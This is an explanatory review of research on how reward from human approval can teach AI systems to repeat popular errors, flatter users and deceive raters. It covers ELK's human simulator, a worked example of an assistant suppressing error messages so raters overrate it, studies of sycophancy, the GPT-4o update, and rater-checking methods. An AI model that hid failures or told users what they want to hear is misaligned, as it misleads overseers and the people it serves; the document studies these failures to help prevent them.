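*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system took a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos they would like. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. But if the predictor can foresee what a tampered camera will show, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculations.

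To get at that information, the developers add a *reporter*, which draws on the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest about the complicated ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce:

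- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It gives the answer that people should believe.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the planned actions would conclude. It gives the answer that people would believe.

If the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits those answers better than the direct translator does, because it copies the mistake. At q = 0.2, the direct translator would agree with a typical rater on 92 of the hundred questions, while a simulator that gave the shared belief would agree on 98.

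If the developers notice that the ten disputed questions are unreliable and remove them, both reporters' answers will match the raters' on all 90 that remain, so those questions will give no reason to prefer either reporter. The difference will show up only later, on questions that people can't answer themselves, which are the ones the developers built the reporter for.

Training need not produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that honesty would generalise, since the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that representation may be the easiest way to answer. They look for any conceivable case in which a training strategy would fail, however unlikely, so we can't infer from their examples how often it would.

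It is hard to tell the two reporters apart by their answers. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, on the grounds that a human simulator has little use for that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary a great deal without giving any more information about the diamond.

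### Raters who see only part of what happened

The people watching the vault are wrong because of what the camera leaves out, so they can be wrong without sharing a mistaken belief about diamonds. Lang and colleagues analyse mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what a system has done. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on someone's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

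They compare two quantities. One is the true value of what the assistant did, G. The other is its apparent value, G_obs, which is the value a rater would expect after seeing the log. If the apparent value is higher, the *overestimation error* is G_obs − G. If the true value is higher, the *underestimation error* is G − G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a policy that really is the best:

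- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy increases the average overestimation error and also looks better to raters.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy reduces the average underestimation error but does worse in fact.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the first of these comes about. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a failed one is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if it doesn't, and not trying is worth 0. An attempt works half the time. An assistant that always shows errors averages (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5, which is also how well it appears to do. An assistant that hides them averages (6 − 6) / 2 = 0.

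When the log is silent, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid one, she values the silent log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The assistant that hides its errors therefore appears to achieve (6 − 0.6) / 2 = 2.7, and training will favour it even though it does worse. To prevent this, she would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

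Overjustification comes from too much suspicion among raters. In another of the paper's examples, the log stays empty when an installation succeeds, unless the assistant chooses to produce a long record that nobody wants to read. If raters tend to think an empty log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the long record. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that she did last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A system whose raters tend to doubt the truth about memory might similarly fill its answer with citations and never discuss the witness they asked about.

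Lang and colleagues consider the case where what the rater sees depends only on what happened, without any randomness. They prove that if one policy looks best to raters but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look it, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second. This holds even for a reward model trained on an unlimited number of comparisons.

The raters in this model have sound values. They want the software to work and would mark the assistant down if they knew about the hidden error. But they can judge only the evidence that reaches them, so even if people's aversion to being deceived tracked truth perfectly, a reward learned from it could favour concealment.

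The model also covers shared errors, because it allows the rater to hold any belief about what she can't see. Someone judging an answer about eyewitnesses can read all of it, but she can't see how memory works, so she relies on what she has always heard. Although a full log would correct a rater's judgment of the software, a longer answer about memory might not change her mind.

Lang and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Unlike the definition used so far, theirs doesn't require a purpose. Their experiments are small simulations with artificial raters, which mostly confirm the calculations. Only measurements of trained systems can show how far real systems behave this way.

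### People who are paid to seem truthful

People can face a similar incentive. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, recruited 750 American social media users, half Democrats and half Republicans, including those who leaned towards either party. Half of the users were senders, who learned the right answer to a factual question, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than US citizens. Each sender then chose to send a receiver either the true answer or the false one, and the receiver rated how likely the message was to be true.

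Some senders could earn more if receivers rated them as truthful. They chose the false message 7.3 percentage points more often than senders whose earnings did not depend on the ratings, who chose it about 21% of the time.

They did so because they were adapting to their audience. Senders made a separate choice for each belief the receiver might hold. Those paid for ratings were about 25 percentage points more likely to send the false message if the receiver was certain of the false answer than if the receiver was certain of the true one. Among the other senders, the difference was about 6 points, which could have been chance. With the receiver's stated belief held constant, senders paid for ratings were also 7.1 points more likely to send a falsehood if it suited the receiver's party than if the truth did.

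The receivers didn't notice. They rated both groups of senders as equally truthful, even though they knew how the senders earned their money and could earn more themselves by rating accurately.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) provides independent evidence of the bias that these senders were catering to. Participants first estimated a quantity, choosing a number that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source of unknown reliability then told them whether it was too high or too low. Since participants considered both messages equally likely, neither should have changed how much they trusted the source. However, they tended to trust it more when its message suited their politics, on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change.

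A simple model in the 2023 paper shows when a sender will give in. Let τ be what telling the truth is worth to her in itself, and γ what a rating of 100% is worth. Let λ be the strength of the receiver's bias. A receiver who expects honesty gives a welcome message a rating of 1 and an unwelcome one a rating of 1 − λ/2. When the truth is unwelcome, the sender tells it only if

τ ≥ γλ/2.

If λ is 0.4, for example, an unwelcome truth lowers her rating by 20 points, and she will tell it if honesty is worth at least a fifth of a perfect rating to her. Even senders paid for ratings sent the truth about 70% of the time, so most senders evidently valued honesty or had some other reason to tell the truth. A reward that comes only from ratings has no term for honesty, so τ is zero and any bias makes the falsehood more rewarding.

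### When persuasion makes people more honest

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 276 students in San Diego to choose between describing a real news event and a made-up one in a 30-second video. Some students earned money only if a viewer believed the video, and the rest earned it either way. Some were offered $20 for a lie and $10 for the truth, and others were offered $10 for either. The share who chose to tell the truth was as follows.

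| | Paid only if a viewer believed them | Paid either way |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and lie paid the same | 94% | 90% |
| Lie paid double | 67% | 18% |

When lying paid double, students who had to persuade someone were almost four times as likely to tell the truth as students who did not. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think this is because people expect the truth to be more convincing. In an earlier experiment, 100 students each recorded one true and one false video. They expected viewers to believe the true ones 67% of the time and the false ones 51% of the time. Viewers actually believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones.

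But the expectation that viewers would believe true videos more often may explain only part of the difference. With the earlier students' expectations, a true video would earn an average of 0.67 × $10 = $6.70 and a false one 0.51 × $20 = $10.20. Lying would still pay $3.50 more, compared with $10 more when payment was certain. If students had expected viewers to believe both kinds equally often, at 51%, lying would have paid $5.10 more. Most of the drop in the extra pay from lying therefore comes from the risk of earning nothing. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia themselves calculate that these expectations could explain the choices if students also moderately disliked lying and risk.

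In both experiments, people who needed to be believed moved towards what they thought would be believed. Thaler's senders knew what the receiver already thought, which was sometimes false. The students in San Diego knew nothing about their viewers' beliefs, and the stories were mostly about distant conflicts, disasters and the arts, on which a viewer might have no opinion. The students also had to invent a story and tell it to a camera, and may have worried that the invention would show, whereas Thaler's senders only had to choose between two ready-made sentences.

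An AI system answering a question about memory is more like Thaler's senders, because its raters already have an opinion. Training also adjusts it to the ratings they actually give, so it doesn't have to guess what persuades them. That would correct the students' overestimate of how persuasive the truth is. If viewers' ratings had been the reward, true stories would have had an advantage of only four percentage points, even where viewers had no particular reason to prefer the false ones. A widely shared error could easily outweigh that advantage.

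## What trained systems show

If raters reward what they already believe, a system should repeat popular errors more often after training on their ratings than before it. To test this, researchers have to distinguish three things an answer might match: the user's belief, the common belief, and the truth. Suppose a user says that memory works like a video camera. A system that agrees may be following her or the public, since most people think so too. The test is more informative if she correctly says that memory doesn't work that way, because a system that follows common belief would then contradict her, while one that follows its user or the truth would agree. Most research on sycophancy measures only whether a system gives in to its user.

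### Popular errors without a user

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models answer truthfully or repeat popular misconceptions when the user has stated no opinion. Its 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, are ones that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Lin and colleagues say one would expect this if models learn false answers from the text they imitate, because a better imitator also reproduces more popular errors.

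A system can therefore pick up popular errors before any rater has judged its answers. But the human score suggests that most of these errors are not shared beliefs in the sense used here. If the people tested were typical, a system that always gave the majority's answer would have done far better than the models. The models were also early ones, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers still use the questions, but often add a user's opinion to them, which tests deference to the user rather than popular error.

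### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for the AI developer Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

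In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher than the explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It scored the false answer higher than a correction without an explanation for 95% of all the misconceptions. An accurate answer may therefore have to include its evidence to win approval.

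These crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment comes close to testing shared belief. But a worker who chose the false answer may have shared the error, been misled by good writing, or thought it kinder to agree. And the "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, which may not be the ones most people believe.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They had an AI grader judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader's verdicts matched the human majority's on 92% of 299 test examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

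| Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers judging as if they were the user (Anthropic's data) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters only weakly preferred agreement overall, and part of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings do not simply train models to flatter. Yet on invalid moral claims, users of Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin, while the annotators in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The result therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are rating. It also covers only agreement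 with the user's claim, because the data don't show whether the raters or the public believed that claim.

### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When they rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators often said they were unsure because the models' explanations weren't convincing. On the other task, programming, hardly anyone has a prior belief about whether a particular program works. Approval can therefore diverge from truth without any shared misconception, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error messages.

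Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, have since worked out when such training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards reward. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, then

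new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)).

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the reward for agreeing is 1.39 higher than for disagreeing, the gap that an 80/20 split among raters produces. With β = 1, the odds are multiplied by 4 and the model agrees half the time. With β = 2, they are multiplied by 16 and it agrees 80% of the time. Moderate pressure changes little if the model was already confident of the truth. If it initially agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 raises this to just 4%.

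Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Training on the same reward could therefore make a system less truthful on some questions and more truthful on most.

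Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give kinder feedback on arguments the user liked. The outcome evidently depends on the training method, the starting model and the raters.

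Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement either to be supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest where people rate answers to their own questions, as they do on Chatbot Arena. The large margin there for invalid moral claims fits this prediction, but overall Anthropic's crowd workers favoured agreement slightly more than Arena users did.

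### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had reached all users by 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the likely cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update based on the users' response.

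We would expect this if users reward agreement, and their enthusiasm for the update shows why approval is a poor check on a system trained for approval. But the episode also shows that a different reward had been restraining sycophancy until then. OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode doesn't tell us much about shared belief, because a user who wants to hear that his impulsive plan is brilliant may be the only person who thinks so.

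In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues measured how such agreement affects people. Participants who received advice about a conflict from a sycophantic system became less willing to repair it. In two studies, participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic system's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Participants presumably did not know the advice was bad, since they had heard only their own side of the conflict.

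Questions like these have no agreed right answer, so researchers need some other standard. ELEPHANT, a test by Cheng's group, includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model counts as sycophantic if it absolves someone the forum condemned. A model could therefore score well on this part of the test by matching the forum's verdicts, and its apparent resistance to sycophancy might, in this report's terms, be conformity to shared belief.

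### Human ratings or earlier training

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training with preference ratings without checking whether the model was already sycophantic. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (*pretraining*), then usually have it imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), and then train it on preference ratings. Yang and colleagues tested three small families of models whose developers published the versions from each stage. The averages over the three families are as follows.

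| What counts as sycophantic | After pretraining | After imitating examples | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sharing the opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or sparing the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. In the OLMo 3 family, one of the larger increases came from a later stage that rewarded answers that can be checked automatically. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points, even though that stage used no human raters.

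This doesn't entirely rule out a role for human ratings. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, many of the example answers were written by other AI systems that had already gone through preference training. Ratings may therefore have influenced the models indirectly. In all three families, an internal pattern that the researchers had linked to sycophancy was also stronger in the answers marked as preferred than in the rejected ones. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so larger ones may behave differently.

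Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that counting changed answers confuses how far a suggestion pushes a model with how strongly the model preferred its original answer. A model changes its answer only if the push is larger than that preference. If a model prefers the right answer by 2 units, measured as a difference in log-probability, a suggestion that shifts it 3 units towards a wrong answer will make it switch. If later training increases its preference to 5 units, the same 3-unit shift will no longer change its answer.

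One study tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Training after pretraining multiplied the models' leads for their preferred answers over the alternatives by two to twenty, so models could seem more resistant without giving users' suggestions any less weight. All the models that had only been pretrained already responded to who made a suggestion, for example by giving a professor more weight than a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind, these models and their released versions gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases. Yet the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had at least half as much effect as a professor's statement that the answer was B.

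When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while released models dropped more than half of their weakly held correct answers. When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, models with later training adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the suggestion came before the question. Tülu 3 models gave in most after being trained to imitate examples, and preference training then made them somewhat less likely to give in. OLMo 2 models gave in more after every stage of training.

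This seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that pretrained models dropped correct answers most often. But the objections in Yang's study later included reasons and citations, while the one Yao and colleagues used gave no reason. A model that ignores an unexplained objection may still accept a bad argument. Deference can also begin very early in training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion words or word fragments of its training text.

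Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI system write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that avoid corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. After 1,000 steps of training, a small model graded for such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one graded for their opposites. The researchers had picked 20 values they expected to have this effect, and values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

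### How much newer models give in

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were evidently adapting to the particular user rather than only following the majority. Because the users were invented, these figures don't estimate how often this happens in practice.

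The same problem appears with plain facts. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), three Chinese models gave wrong answers that matched a user's stated false belief. Telling them not to be sycophantic didn't make two of them, DeepSeek and Doubao, more accurate. Letting the models reason before answering helped only in some cases.

### False majorities

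Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted Asch's experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own* to test whether a majority can mislead a model. They gave 12 openly available models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other "participants". The models switched from their own answer to the majority's 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they had to reason first. Some of the questions were logic puzzles or written versions of Asch's line comparisons, which contain all the evidence needed to answer them. At least on those, a model that followed the majority was ignoring evidence it had been given.

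Group labels changed how much the model conformed to the majority. Conformity was 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when it belonged to another. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect. Adding one dissenter who gave the right answer made little difference if the dissenter had the same label as the majority. If the majority shared the model's label and the dissenter didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. A listener who treated answers as evidence would become more confident in the majority after hearing the dissenter only if she thought the dissenter was usually wrong, and a label such as "Group Green" is no reason to think that.

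But much of this apparent conformity may have nothing to do with other people. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six models a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked again. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts increased the effect, but saying only that a person had given it did not reliably do so. A model that repeats what a majority says may therefore be responding to the text itself, much as people find a claim truer after reading it several times. An experiment on false majorities needs to include an unattributed wrong answer for comparison, or it will overestimate the group's influence.

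The newest systems also move towards a majority, at least when its answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, choose words to complete ten sentences. They asked each question 100 times without other people's answers and 100 times with the answers of ten invented participants. A model chose a word 49 percentage points more often when the participants preferred it, if the word was an alternative the model already used often in that sentence. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its most frequent choice, and there was no increase for a word with a very different meaning. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

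The models' switching looks more like someone taking advice on a close call than like Asch's participants denying what they could see. But several words can acceptably complete such a sentence, so switching between them isn't an error. The test doesn't show what these models would do if ten people agreed on a plausible falsehood, which is the case that matters for shared misconceptions.

The researchers invented all of these majorities and put them in the prompt. If most people really believed an error, it would also appear in the text that models learn from, and raters would tend to believe it too, so it could affect a system at every stage. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters pass their misconceptions on to systems by choosing what feels right to them, but they did not measure this. Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring it in the experiment with 266 misconceptions, but they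 recorded only which answers the crowd workers preferred. Asking the workers beforehand what they believed would have shown whether those who chose the false answers already shared the error.

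## Choosing a training target and checking it

A developer should first check whether raters give the same answer the same rating each time they see it, because a rater who calls an answer honest on Monday and dishonest on Friday may have no view of it. The developer can then ask raters what they believe before showing them an answer, to find out whether they favor answers that match their own false beliefs.

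### Whether raters have a stable view

Ghafouri and colleagues start from a problem that survey researchers have known about since 1964, when Converse found that people who answered the same political questions twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task demands it.
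- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a badly designed task or a rater who misread it.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across different wordings, and predicts what the person does.

To tell these apart, a developer can show raters the same item again later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers out of 100, the same person's scores for two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

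In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated content as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

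Almost one label in five therefore depended on whether those raters were included, but the new labels aren't necessarily better. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from raters who always choose the end of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use those traits to screen raters in advance and has to repeat some items to detect it. They think even a small set of repeated items would help.

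The tests have a more serious limitation for judgments of honesty, because a rater can consistently apply the wrong standard. Someone who thinks that any answer contradicting common knowledge is dishonest may say so every time, however the question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect raters who steadily interpret a criterion in their own way. They suggest interviewing raters or testing for *differential item functioning*, which means comparing how different groups respond to particular items. For example, a developer could compare raters who are equally strict about invented statistics and fake quotations. If only those who believe that memory works like a video camera rate a correction of that belief as dishonest, that rating measures their beliefs about memory.

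*Using lying to detect human values* (2018) suggests another way to find out what people really value, which is to train an AI system to recognise lies about facts and then have it examine people's statements about values. This assumes that people lie about both in the same way. A reader objected that people who claim values they don't have usually believe what they say. A rater who sincerely thinks the correction is dishonest would also pass any lie detector.

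### Questions that most people get wrong

Once the ratings are reasonably stable, the developer needs test questions on which the shared belief is false. These allow an estimate of q, the probability that a rater knows the truth about such a question after reading the answer. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Survey people like the raters on claims for which the evidence is settled. Keep the claims that most people get wrong and expect others to get wrong too.
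2. Ask the raters what they believe about these claims, mixed in with other questions.
3. Later, show them a true answer with its evidence and a popular false answer of similar length and polish, and ask which is more honest.
4. For each question, divide the number of raters who chose the true answer by the number who judged the pair.

The test should include as many questions on which the shared belief is right as questions on which it is wrong. Otherwise raters may realise that the popular answer is always wrong, and a system could do well by contradicting what most people think.

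Suppose 50 raters judge the pair about memory and 35% choose the true answer. The standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50) ≈ 0.07, so the real figure is probably between 22% and 48%, which is enough to conclude that training on approval would favour the error. If 45% had chosen the true answer, the range would be about 31% to 59%, and the developer would need more raters.

The developer should count the questions on which q is below one half rather than average q over all questions, because a system may learn to recognise those questions and repeat the error only on them.

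Repeating the test under other conditions can show why raters reject the truth. If 20% choose the true answer without evidence and 60% choose it with evidence, the developer can fix much of the problem by rewarding answers that include evidence. If evidence makes no difference but 60% choose the true answer when told that most people have accepted the correction, the raters are following shared belief, and better arguments are unlikely to help.

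These estimates of q will probably be too optimistic. The test can only include errors that somebody has already discovered, and some raters will have read the correction. The best substitute for testing errors that experts still share may be to choose errors that are common in one country and rare in another, and recruit raters where the error is common.

### What to reward

If q is low on too many questions, the developer needs a different target. The main candidates are as follows.

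| What earns the reward | A true answer beats a popular error if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Most raters know the truth or the answer convinces them | Errors that raters share |
| Approval after checking the evidence | The evidence convinces most raters | Evidence that raters can't follow or don't trust |
| Agreement with an outcome or a proof | Somebody can observe the outcome or check the proof | Most questions have neither |
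| Winning a debate before a judge | The judge can follow the better argument | A skilful case for the popular error |
| Being more popular than people expect | Those who know the truth expect many others to be wrong | Errors that are themselves unexpectedly popular |

Developers can easily collect approval ratings for any answer. These ratings are the right measure of qualities such as clarity and tact, which the reader is best placed to judge. But if raters give only one overall score, a true answer can score lower than a false one because it is blunt. Developers can avoid this by asking raters separately whether an answer is accurate and whether they liked it, then using the second rating only to choose between answers that have passed a check for accuracy.

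Raters who check the evidence first will make fewer mistakes. Developers can give them sources and time, and pay them for correct judgments, which also discourages answers given only out of loyalty. If checking takes 20 minutes instead of two, the same budget buys a tenth as many ratings. The smaller set can still be more useful, because a thousand ratings with a q of 0.8 favour the truth, while ten thousand with a q of 0.2 only measure the error more precisely. But careful raters may mistake five articles that quote one expert for five independent sources, and whoever selects the evidence strongly influences their verdict.

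For some questions, developers can leave raters out altogether. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a computer can check a formal proof. Forecasts work too if the developer chooses a suitable penalty. Suppose a system has to say how likely a witness to a staged robbery is to remember the colour of the robber's jacket, and 70% of witnesses do. The penalty is

(forecast − outcome)²,

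where the outcome is 1 if the witness remembers and 0 if she doesn't. A system that says 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. One that says 0.95, because people think memory works like a recording, averages 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27. The accurate forecast does better whatever anybody believes.

The weakness of this target is that it covers only some questions. A question about the causes of a war has no future outcome to check an answer against, and a test can be wrong or incomplete. A system that learns to give correct answers where a computer can check them may still flatter its users elsewhere, as the OLMo 3 models did. Some researchers expect rewards based on such checks to make human feedback less important. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this possible, but note that human judgments remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

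In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides which one gets the reward. The judge doesn't need to know the answer in advance, because each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes. If one claimed that a software installation had succeeded, for example, its opponent could point out the command that hid the error messages. This is an advantage over ordinary ratings, where a popular false answer can be supported by bad arguments that nobody rebuts.

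But the judge starts with the same beliefs as everyone else. If she resents being contradicted, or if a popular error takes one sentence to argue and three pages of statistics to refute, the false side may still win. Developers can run debates on questions that most people get wrong and count how often the true side wins. If it usually loses, rewarding the winners will only make systems better at defending popular errors.

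### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to recover a correct answer that only a minority knows. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, suppose that 65% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expect 75% to say so. "No" then gets 35% of the votes instead of the expected 25%, so the method chooses "no" even though most people voted "yes". This is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg.

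The predictions help because people who know about Harrisburg usually also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they expect many others to get the question wrong. People who believe it is Philadelphia are less likely to suspect that anyone disagrees. If those who say "yes" expect 80% to agree with them, and those who say "no" expect 66% to say "yes", the average prediction is

0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 66 ≈ 75.

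A simple argument shows why this should work more generally. Suppose everyone agrees that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it weren't. Anyone who isn't certain whether it is the capital will predict a percentage in between. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 65% say "yes", which is less than the average prediction. If it were the capital, 90% would say "yes", which is more than the average prediction. In both cases, the right answer gets more votes than people expect.

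The argument depends on several assumptions:

- People roughly agree on how the vote would go if each answer were right.
- An answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong.
- People say what they believe and what they really expect others to say.
- Enough people vote that chance has little effect on the result.

The method can fail when these assumptions are false. Simons and Chabris found that 63% of people thought memory works like a video camera. If people expect 70% to think so, the method labels the claim false, but if they expect 55%, it labels it true. Simons and Chabris didn't ask for predictions, so we don't know which would happen. The method can also select a fringe belief. If 4% of people believe the earth is flat and others expect only 2% to believe it, the method labels that belief true. People who know how the method works could also help their own side by predicting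 that few will agree with them.

Training a system directly on the surprisingly popular answer would therefore be risky. But the method could be a cheap way to find questions that deserve a closer look. The developer could send specialists the questions where the method's answer differs from the majority's.

### Honesty as a written rule

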